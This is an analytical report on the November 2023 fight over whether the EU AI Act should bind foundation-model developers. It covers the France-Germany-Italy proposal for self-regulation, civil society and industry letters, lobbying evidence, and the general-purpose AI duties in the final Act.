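# Civil society letters against exempting foundation models from the EU AI Act, November 2023

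## What did France, Germany and Italy propose for foundation models?

On 18 November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct for the developers of foundation models, in place of the legal obligations that negotiators were planning to include in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Foundation models are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted by other companies to many tasks. GPT-4, the model underneath OpenAI's ChatGPT, was the usual example. The European Commission had proposed the Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, and by the autumn of 2023 the EU's institutions had settled much of the text, but not the rules for foundation models. Civil society organisations urged the negotiators to keep the obligations. For some weeks it looked as if the disagreement might stop the whole law from passing.

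### A law about uses

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to how people use it. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* explains that riskier uses, such as law enforcement, would bring duties to assess and reduce risk. Harmless uses would bring few or none. Negotiators called this the risk-based approach, and people on both sides of the later dispute claimed to be defending it.

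The scheme sets rules according to a product's purpose, so the maker of software that ranks job applicants can look up which rules apply. A foundation model has no particular purpose, and the same one can end up in a tutoring app, a bank's credit checks and a customer-service chatbot. The companies that build those products, known as downstream providers, often cannot find out what data went into the model or where it tends to fail.

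The 2021 draft had no provisions for general-purpose AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes how governments in the Council tried to fill the gap. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in 2021, added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the law until someone put it to a regulated use. France, which chaired in 2022, attached duties to general-purpose AI that might serve in high-risk systems. The Czech government, which chaired next, wanted all the high-risk duties to apply. France had thus taken a first step toward model-level rules a year and a half before it opposed them in 2023.

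An EU law like the AI Act needs approval from the directly elected Parliament and from the Council, which represents the 27 national governments. After each adopts a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues, and officials hold technical meetings in between. The government that holds the Council's six-month presidency, which was Spain in late 2023, negotiates for the Council and can offer only what the other governments have authorised in a mandate. To pass the Council, the law needs the votes of at least 15 governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so they could block the Act with one ally.

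### Parliament's duties and Spain's tiers

A group of Members of the European Parliament (2023) had promised in April rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, a result given in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. The new Article 28b covered every foundation model, whatever its size or eventual use, open-source models included. Before release, a developer would have to:

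- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- apply standards that cut energy use and waste;
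- write documentation and instructions that let downstream providers meet their own duties;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models would have the additional duty of building in safeguards against illegal output. The law firm Linklaters noted that they would also have to make sure users knew a machine had produced the content and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in the training data.

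Many governments found this too broad, so Spain, which held the Council presidency, sought a compromise. It set out its plan in a note to the other governments on 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note proposed a tiered approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. Much of the plan relied on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find how it can go wrong.

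| Tier | What falls into it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model, its training and internal red-teaming; evaluate it against standard benchmarks; inform downstream providers and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Models above a threshold of training compute | All of the above, plus red-teaming by outside testers, a system for assessing and reducing risk, and checks by independent auditors |
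| General-purpose AI systems used at scale | Systems with 10,000 business users or 45 million end users (provisional figures) | Red-teaming by outside testers and a system for assessing and reducing risk |

The compute threshold was measured in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Spain wanted to set it at the level it expected the best models of 2024 and 2025 to reach. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold could argue that the model was not very capable, and a new AI Office inside the Commission could place a model in the stricter tier even if it fell below the threshold. The office could also demand documents and, as a last resort, suspend a model. The Spanish presidency worried about "systemic risk", meaning harm on the scale of danger to public health or mass disinformation in elections.

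Spain's plan already included a voluntary code of conduct. Developers of very capable models would write it together, because nobody yet had a good way to assess the models' risks. The code was meant to help developers meet a legal duty, but France, Germany and Italy soon asked for a code without that duty.

### The talks break down

At the trilogue of 24 October, the Council and Parliament seemed close to agreement on tiers, and Parliament dropped its demand for the same rules for every model. Spain circulated a draft text on 5 November. Taylor Wessing reports that the Council still wanted the Commission to define the top tier within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November Spain proposed that the Commission alone should investigate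 and enforce the duties on foundation models.

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. Spain, which was negotiating for the Council, therefore had no clear mandate at the next day's technical meeting with Parliament, and Parliament's representatives walked out together, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The following week, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10 per cent at most.

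Commentators called the three governments' move a U-turn, and it did reverse the position in the Council's earlier drafts. However, TIME lists public signs of the change from October. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had said after a Franco-German cabinet meeting that the two countries did not want to affect the development of models in Europe, and ministers from all three countries had met in Rome and promised to cut "unnecessary administrative burdens" on companies. The paper the three governments circulated on 18 November used the same phrase.

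### The non-paper

That paper was a non-paper, an informal, non-binding document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in the application. They wanted the Act to separate general-purpose AI systems, which it could regulate, from the underlying models, which it should not burden with "un-tested norms". Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the rules could therefore apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4.

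For the models themselves, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Little would be mandatory beyond a model card, a kind of data sheet, which each developer would have to write and make available for every foundation model. The card would include the information people need to understand how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments' examples, taken from existing industry practice, were the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts in training), the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security. The codes could follow the principles from the G7's Hiroshima process and Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes.

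Under the proposal, an AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies that noticed a breach of the code would report it to this body, which would publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first. After an observation period of unstated length, the EU could set up a system of sanctions if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the failures. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact.

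A developer that published a model card with too little information therefore risked bad publicity and, some years later, a debate about whether to create penalties. Those penalties would cover only breaches of transparency. The governments said the codes would also protect models against abuse, but they did not propose even possible sanctions for security failures.

They also rejected the "two-tier approach", without giving a reason in the text. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* cites a Reuters report that if a code bound only the big, mostly American providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. This argument is odd coming from governments that wanted light rules for everyone, because it implies that customers value binding commitments.

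### The case for it

Industry had been making the claim about applications for weeks. *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023), an October letter from the German and French digital industry associations Bitkom and Numeum, argued that a risk arises only in a specific use case, so rules for models as such abandon the logic of the law. The argument has some merit. Whoever deploys a model in a hospital knows the patients, the staff and the consequences of an error, and the developer usually does not. But the three governments did not apply the claim consistently. The bias studies and red-teaming in their proposal test a model before anyone has applied it, and they make little sense if models carry no risks of their own. Civil society organisations began by challenging the premise that risk arises only in use.

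The economic argument probably weighed more. Most large models came from American companies, and European governments wanted some of their own. President Emmanuel Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and Germany had said in August that it would almost double its public funding for AI research, to nearly €1 billion. A German spokesperson told TIME that regulating foundation models "too much too early" would most hurt the companies at the forefront. The worry is reasonable, because compliance has fixed costs that a company with thousands of lawyers and engineers can bear more easily than a start-up can. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, made that point about Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer of language models.

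Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha's French counterpart, told TIME that rules should target "applications, not infrastructure", and that anything else would invite regulatory capture by US firms. Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of Mistral's owners and advisers. Fortune (2023) reported that he helped organise an open letter in June in which more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, warned that companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. In October O warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. The company had unusually good access to the people who wrote French policy, though this does not prove that it wrote the policy itself.

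Aleph Alpha's position is less clear. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said in October that there was no need to regulate "foundational technology at all". Yet on 24 October the company co-signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Its signatories did not oppose tiers in principle, and they accepted documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. They also proposed outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards for developers that kept their models closed, which is much more than the three governments asked for 25 days later.

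The signatories rejected the compute threshold. They argued that the amount of computation used in training indicates a model's size rather than its danger, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. This was the best technical objection to the Spanish plan. The presidency had partly conceded it, admitting that the measure was based only on research into language models and would need replacing as better tests arrived. But the objection applies only to one way of drawing the line between tiers and does not affect the case for binding duties.

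The large business associations joined the debate while the non-paper was circulating. On 17 November Table.Media reported that BDI and MEDEF, the main industry federations of Germany and France, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) followed on 23 November, co-signed by 32 national associations. It backed the governments that wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency, and it asked negotiators not to regulate young European firms "out of existence". DigitalEurope's members include Airbus and SAP but also Apple and Google, as The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* pointed out, so it did not speak only for European challengers.

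DigitalEurope also supplied the campaign's most concrete number, saying that a firm of 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" for putting a single AI-enabled product on the market. It presented this as the Commission's own data, citing page 153 of the study that supported the Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 draft. That draft had no duties for foundation models, so the figure, which is for a company selling a finished product, cannot be an estimate of what Article 28b or the Spanish tiers would have cost. The draft also reserved its expensive requirements for high-risk uses. DigitalEurope did not mention that costs of that size would therefore apply only to a high-risk product.

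If anything, the number supports the opposite conclusion. A small firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model has to show that the product is safe, and it can do that more cheaply if the model's developer must hand over test results and documentation. Some industry groups made this point in their letters. The European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs, wrote to the Commission on 24 November that stricter obligations for foundation models would drive companies out of Europe, but it also asked that developers "be obliged" to share information on data, parameters and evaluation tests with the companies downstream. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 smaller firms, said on 30 November that it agreed with the three governments, but warned that without adequate documentation its members would face a liability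 risk they could not manage. It favoured a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers. Much of European business thus opposed the upper tier of obligations but wanted a good part of the lower tier in law.

### The last weeks before the final trilogue

A European Parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Voss, a conservative who was not hostile to business, said that Parliament could not accept the non-paper, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties.

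The Commission had a compromise ready on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the name that the final Act kept. All developers of such models would have to keep technical documentation in the form of model cards, an idea taken from the three governments. Accounts differ on the additional rules for the most powerful models. TIME described only a non-binding code of conduct. Taylor Wessing found extra monitoring duties for models with systemic risk, with computing power as the first measure of that risk, but no mention of sanctions. Under either account, the compromise was weaker than the October plan. After the three institutions met on 21 November, officials expected to use it as the basis for negotiations.

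Parliament responded in a working document of 24 November. Its negotiators would accept codes of practice, the law firm DLA Piper reported, if the codes were added to transparency duties for all foundation models and if small companies, civil society and academics drafted them. For models with systemic risk, they wanted binding rules on evaluation and testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact, and power for the AI Office to examine a model and its documentation. They offered to exempt models used in basic research. The Spanish presidency replied at a technical meeting on 27 November that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

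On 1 December the governments' ambassadors approved a revised mandate for Spain, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. In an undated presidency note from the Council of the European Union, written late in the year, Spain asked the governments to accept new rules for general-purpose AI models, to consider adding energy measurements to the codes of practice for models with systemic risk, and to consider exempting open-source models without such risk. The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December. Within 22 hours the negotiators had agreed terms for foundation models, which Agence Europe judged closer to Parliament's than to those of France, Germany and Italy.

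## What did the civil society organisations demand, and how good were their arguments?

European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC are not known to have signed a joint letter on foundation models in November 2023. EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch campaign on digital rights, and BEUC represents Europe's consumer organisations. In September, all four and about a hundred other groups signed a statement, published by Amnesty International (2023), but it concerned Article 6 of the draft Act, which defines the uses of AI that count as high-risk. A new clause in that article would have let developers judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

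Each of the four had taken a position on foundation models earlier in the year. In the spring, AlgorithmWatch called on the German government in particular to regulate general-purpose AI from the development stage onward. It backed recommendations by eight researchers, including Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute. The researchers wanted the law to hold developers accountable for their data and design choices, and to stop them from using a standard disclaimer to pass on responsibility.

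In July Access Now, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and ten other groups drafted the *Civil society statement on fundamental rights in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. BEUC did not sign it. The statement demanded, among many other things, clear obligations on the providers of general-purpose AI, so that smaller providers and users would not carry burdens better suited to the original developer. EDRi's Sarah Chander also complained that Parliament's Article 28b covered less than earlier work on general-purpose AI had, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying.

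BEUC made more specific demands in a letter of 2 October 2023. It urged policymakers to follow Article 28b, to cover all generative AI whether or not the use was high-risk, and to apply the rules to every company. Three weeks later it called the tiers then taking shape "unclear and complex", according to Mangin's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

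All of this came before the non-paper. When the three governments circulated it, EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch were focusing their joint letters on other issues. Their 23 October letter to Parliament's lead negotiators, published as Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), made no demand about foundation models. Their 29 November letter to the Council, backed by 16 organisations according to EDRi's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), dealt only with AI in policing, migration control and national security. On 8 December, during the final talks, 70 groups and 34 experts wrote again about police AI, in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023).

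### Who answered the three governments

Other groups challenged the non-paper directly. Around 24 November, Don't Spy EU, The Good Lobby, Privacy Network and three other organisations wrote to Italian ministers, members of parliament and diplomats in Brussels (*Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*). They asked Italy to drop the proposal, and questioned why a country with many open-source companies would join two governments that were protecting their own firms.

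On 26 November the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, of the AI4People institute, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) dismissed self-regulation as "NON-regulation" and defended Parliament's text. News reports credited the letter to Atomium, a science and media NGO.

Two days later, AI experts wrote to the German government. They wanted binding rules for the most powerful models and warned that people would regard a weakened Act as "a historic failure". Their supporters included two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *The EU AI Act needs Foundation Model Regulation* (2023).

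Two further letters went to the EU negotiators. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* quotes the first, in which researchers, think tanks and civil society groups backed Spain's tiered plan. The institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also signed it. In the second, sent on the eve of the final talks, the petition organisation Avaaz and eleven other groups told negotiators to resist any suggestion that voluntary codes were enough for general-purpose models. The second letter is the closest match to the one attributed to the four, but none of the four signed it.

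The critics disagreed about which harms to worry about. The Future of Life Institute, which signed the Avaaz letter, had called in the spring for a six-month pause in developing the largest systems. AlgorithmWatch had refused to support the pause, and its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that "horror scenarios" distracted people from harms that were already happening. Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar complaint about talk of existential risk, but it also signed the Avaaz letter. Binding duties suited both groups because a developer can test a model for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities before release.

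### The demands

Open Future, a think tank that supports open-source software and shared knowledge, also published *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) on 28 November. ControlAI, an advocacy group, ran the *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* in November and December. Some demands are only implied. For example, BEUC's wish for outside audits is clearest from its complaint after the December deal, in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023).

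| Demand | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers | Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch; BEUC; Open Future; AI4People; the German experts' letter; the signatories of the Avaaz letter |
| Enforcement | BEUC, which wanted consumers to be able to complain to an authority and sue collectively |
| Responsibility on the original developer | Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch; ControlAI; the supporters of Spain's plan |
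| Coverage beyond the largest models | BEUC; Open Future, for basic duties; AlgorithmWatch, which wanted a wide range of technologies in scope |
| Risk assessment that includes fundamental rights | BEUC and AI4People, by backing Parliament's text |
| Outside checks | BEUC; the supporters of Spain's plan, which included them |
| Transparency about training data | Open Future; BEUC and AI4People, by backing Parliament's text |

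Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch also demanded fundamental rights impact assessments from organisations, such as welfare offices, that put high-risk systems to use. This is a different demand from asking a model's developer to assess risks before release.

The critics disagreed most clearly about the scope of the rules. BEUC argued that consumers do not care whether the company that harmed them is large or small, and that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently. This is a good argument against exempting companies because they are small, but it is weaker against a threshold based on training compute, which would cover a small company that trained a very large model. Daniel Privitera, head of the KIRA research centre, took the opposite view to BEUC in an interview with Visser (2023), *We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models*.

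Open Future's position lay between the two. It wanted documentation for every model, with transparency about training data and the resources used, and heavier duties only for models that well-resourced organisations deploy at scale. It said independent open-source developers could not meet all of Parliament's requirements. This burden was a real weakness in Article 28b, and BEUC's letter did not address it.

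### Would companies regulate themselves?

In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso of Open Future called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. The non-paper did give companies some reason to comply, since breaking the code risked bad publicity and, eventually, sanctions. The important question is whether bad publicity would have been enough to make them comply before sanctions applied.

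Keller and Warso argued that even rich companies would avoid costs such as investment in more interpretable models unless the law required them. They cited a paper, co-written by a former OpenAI board member, that listed this investment among "reducible costs". This is thin evidence, because a phrase in a policy paper does not show how companies behave. Their comparison with social media is better. The EU left online platforms largely to themselves for years before it passed a law on them, the Digital Services Act, and by then researchers and regulators were trying to understand systems that had developed out of their sight.

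Stanford researchers also provided direct evidence by comparing foundation model developers' practices with Parliament's proposed requirements. They found that the companies "rarely disclose adequate information" about data, computing power and deployment, as Corporate Europe Observatory reports. Many models scored especially badly on copyrighted data and energy use. Nobody was forcing the companies to disclose anything at the time, so the study fairly shows what public pressure alone achieved, but it doesn't test how well a code overseen by an official body would work.

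The companies' own lobbying papers are stronger evidence against relying on a voluntary code. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Microsoft called the disclosure of copyrighted training material "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Microsoft also wanted to delete references to independent experts. A voluntary code depends on what developers will accept, and two of the largest had already told governments that they opposed the measures the critics cared about most.

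In AI4People's letter to the three leaders, which EISMD published, the signatories warned that letting each company or sector write its own rules would create a patchwork that was costly to supervise and comply with. That could happen, but the non-paper allowed for a governance body to help write common guidelines, which would have reduced the problem.

The governments said they preferred codes because the norms were "un-tested". AlgorithmWatch partly agreed. The researchers it backed said that methods for evaluating these models were still in dispute, and that a law prescribing narrow tests could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise". This is a reason to keep the method flexible, but lawmakers can do that and still make the duty to test binding. For example, the law can require developers to test for bias and let experts revise the choice of test every year.

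### Who can fix a flaw in the model?

The governments' main premise was that risk arises when someone applies a model. The researchers whom AlgorithmWatch supported answered that the models carry inherent risks that downstream companies "cannot" effectively reduce at the application layer. Google made the opposite case to governments, comparing rules for the most advanced models to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of simply crash-testing the car.

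The crash-test analogy supports the critics more than it supports Google. A crash test makes cars safer because the manufacturer that fails it can redesign the car. A company that rents a model over the internet can test its own product as often as it likes, but it does not control the design of the underlying model. It can still work around a flaw by filtering the model's output, restricting what users ask of it, or switching to another supplier. These measures often work for a particular product, but every other company that uses the model has to find and patch the same flaw for itself.

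Suppose a firm of 20 people builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a large language model from a big American developer. The draft Act treated AI in employment as high-risk, so the firm would have to meet strict duties whatever the negotiators decided about foundation models. Suppose also that the model associates engineers with men because of its training data, and ranks women's applications lower.

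| Task | Parliament's Article 28b | The non-paper |
|---|---|---|
| Check the training data for bias | The developer, by law | The developer, if the code of conduct asks for it |
| Test the model for bias | The developer, by law, before release | The developer, which would report its bias studies in the model card |
| Give the firm usable documentation | The developer, by law | The developer, through the model card |
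| Test the finished hiring tool | The firm, by law | The firm, by law |
| If the developer does too little | It has broken the law | Possible bad publicity, with no sanctions at first |

The firm can detect this bias by submitting identical CVs under men's and women's names. If it then hides the names, the model may still infer an applicant's sex from a career break or a women's football club. Only the developer can examine the training data or retrain the model. Article 28b would require the developer to look for this kind of bias before the firm buys access. The non-paper would give the firm a model card, but no legal basis for requesting more information if the card is vague.

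The firm would have to test its tool in either case, because a developer's general bias test would not show how the model ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Bavaria. Some critics therefore overstated their case. Bareis wrote that the non-paper would move "all compliance and liability costs" onto the companies and agencies downstream, and ControlAI warned that small businesses would be left "entirely liable". The high-risk rules already put most of those costs downstream. The non-paper would, however, have denied small firms an enforceable right to the help they needed to comply with those rules.

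ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in the EU's four most populous countries. Davies reports in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that over four-fifths of them wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damages. The alternative was to shift the blame to smaller businesses and users. Few people would choose that, so the poll is weak evidence for any particular set of rules.

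### Would an exemption help European companies?

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* described the exemption as an attempt to protect Aleph Alpha and Mistral. It would have been a poor way to do so, because it would mainly have benefited their largest competitors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into Spain's strictest tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Privitera argued that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe.

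There were also many more European companies using models than building them. Mistral, one of the builders, had 18 employees at the time. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute expected "European applications built on top of American foundation models". Companies that make such applications benefit from binding duties on their suppliers. AI4People added that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, wanted foundation models regulated.

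The governments had a stronger case about the future. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding and planned to compete with the leading models, so it might soon have crossed a compute threshold. But Open Future supported lighter duties for smaller developers, and Parliament's negotiators had offered to exempt basic research and prototypes. Both measures would reduce the burden on a young company without releasing Google from its obligations.

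Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, did not address these costs. In *France, Germany and Italy risk unravelling landmark AI Act negotiations*, she called "innovation versus regulation" a "false dichotomy" that technology companies had promoted for years. This is fair as a general statement, since plenty of heavily regulated industries innovate. But it does not settle whether a specific duty would cost a start-up more than it could afford, which was the concern that the German and French ministers had raised.

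### What the lobbying figures can show

Many critics believed that lobbying had produced the non-paper. On the day of the final trilogue, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) called the three governments' turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". The group relied largely on its count of meetings. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations (ten with Google alone), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

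Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in the same year. Two-thirds of these meetings (185) were with industry, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022, while civil society's share fell from 13 per cent to about 10 per cent.

These figures are good evidence of access but poor evidence about the non-paper, because the French, German and Italian governments wrote it and the group counted meetings in Brussels. The parliamentary data end on 12 October, five weeks before the non-paper appeared. The meeting counts also don't show whether the lobbying worked. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament voted in June, and Parliament still adopted Article 28b by a huge majority. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that Parliament had by then dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, and attributes this to the lobbyists.

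The documents reveal more than the counts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording beside each institution's text, which few charities have the staff to produce. Microsoft's position paper of 13 October discussed a separate category for the "most capable" models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering such a category, so Microsoft probably knew what was happening in the closed talks. In March, according to the Commission's minutes, Microsoft had asked for rules that focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The three governments used nearly the same words in November, though they did not necessarily take them from Microsoft, since the Commission's 2021 draft was based on the same idea.

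## How far did the December 2023 deal meet the demands?

On 8 December 2023, the negotiators agreed on an AI Act with binding duties for the developers of foundation models. Such duties were the organisations' main demand, but the agreed ones cover less than the organisations wanted. Most developers have to document their models but don't have to make them safer, and no developer has to bring in outside testers.

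### From the announcement to the law

In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Thierry Breton (2023), the commissioner in charge of the Act, announced two tiers of binding rules, the structure that France, Germany and Italy had rejected three weeks earlier. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* listed the duties. All developers would have to write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of their training content. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate and red-team them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency.

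Officials then spent some months writing the full text of the deal. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024) differs in places from the December reports by Parliament, Agence Europe and the Council of the EU (*Artificial intelligence act*, 2023). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the final fines.

| Point | December 2023 | Adopted text |
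|---|---|---|
| Energy | Developers of models with systemic risk report on energy efficiency | Article 55 contains no such duty; energy use belongs in the technical documentation under Article 53 |
| Codes of practice | Available for models with systemic risk | Available to all GPAI developers (Articles 53 and 55) |
| Open-source models without systemic risk | Exempt | Exempt from documentation only (Article 53) |
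| Fines for incorrect information | €7.5 million or 1.5 per cent of turnover | €7.5 million or 1 per cent in general (Article 99), but €15 million or 3 per cent for GPAI developers (Article 101) |
| Small companies | Lower caps on fines | No lower cap for GPAI developers (Article 101) |

More developers must now record how much energy their models consume. They must give the figure to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it.

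### What every developer owes

*Article 53* on the European Commission's website gives every GPAI developer four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested the model, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
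- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. This matters because most of the largest developers are American.

The second duty would help the 20-person firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. If the developer's model card is too vague to use, the firm can now cite a legal duty and complain to the AI Office under Article 89. Under the non-paper, it could have reported a breach of the code to the governance body, but it would have had no legal duty to cite. However, the developer may withhold trade secrets, and if the model is below the upper tier, Article 53 does not require the developer to test it for bias or correct any it finds.

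Parliament had wanted much more from developers of ordinary models. Its Article 28b contained seven general duties, but the deal keeps only the documentation for downstream providers largely intact for every tier. Developers of ordinary models do not have to check their datasets for bias, cut energy use, run a quality management system or register the model. The deal does adopt the principle of binding rules, so Agence Europe was right in that respect that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", but the content of the rules is closer to a reduced version of Spain's October plan.

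Open-source developers have even fewer duties. If they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights (the numbers set in training), its architecture and information on its use, they need not write the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. A small firm that builds on an open model can retrain it, which it could not do with a rented one, but the firm has no right to know how the developer tested the model. Open Future had asked for lighter duties for independent open-source developers, but also for documentation of every model, so the Act exempts these developers from more than Open Future wanted.

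### Where the upper tier begins

Under *Article 51* on the European Commission's website, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold counts all the operations used in training, so a developer that trains the same model on half as many chips for twice as long reaches the same figure.

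Engineers estimate the total as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is more than three times the threshold. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

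6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

The smaller model falls short by a factor of about 120. Even the basic duties may not apply to it, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its later guidelines uses 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

The European Commission estimates that training a model that reaches the upper threshold costs tens of millions of euros. In December 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties noted in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* that only GPT-4 was known to exceed the threshold, though Google had not published a figure for Gemini. According to Mangin, BEUC feared in October that the law would adequately regulate only the systems of very large companies, which is roughly what happened with the safety duties.

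A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it lacks the capabilities the Act presumes, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold as technology improves. These powers address part of the European AI Forum's complaint that any fixed number would soon be out of date. They do not help with a small model that does harm in one narrow field, such as recruitment, but is far less capable than the best models.

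Above the threshold, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds duties that apply from 2 August 2025. Developers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

### What became of the codes

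France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties. The Act imposes legal duties and keeps codes as one way to fulfil them. Until official European standards exist, a developer can follow a code of practice to show that it complies. A developer that chooses not to must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The AI Office organises the drafting. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, it may invite all GPAI developers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and downstream providers only "may support the process". In November Parliament's negotiators had asked for civil society, academics and small companies to do the drafting. But the Commission could write common rules itself if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or proved inadequate, so developers could not escape the duties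 by stalling over the code.

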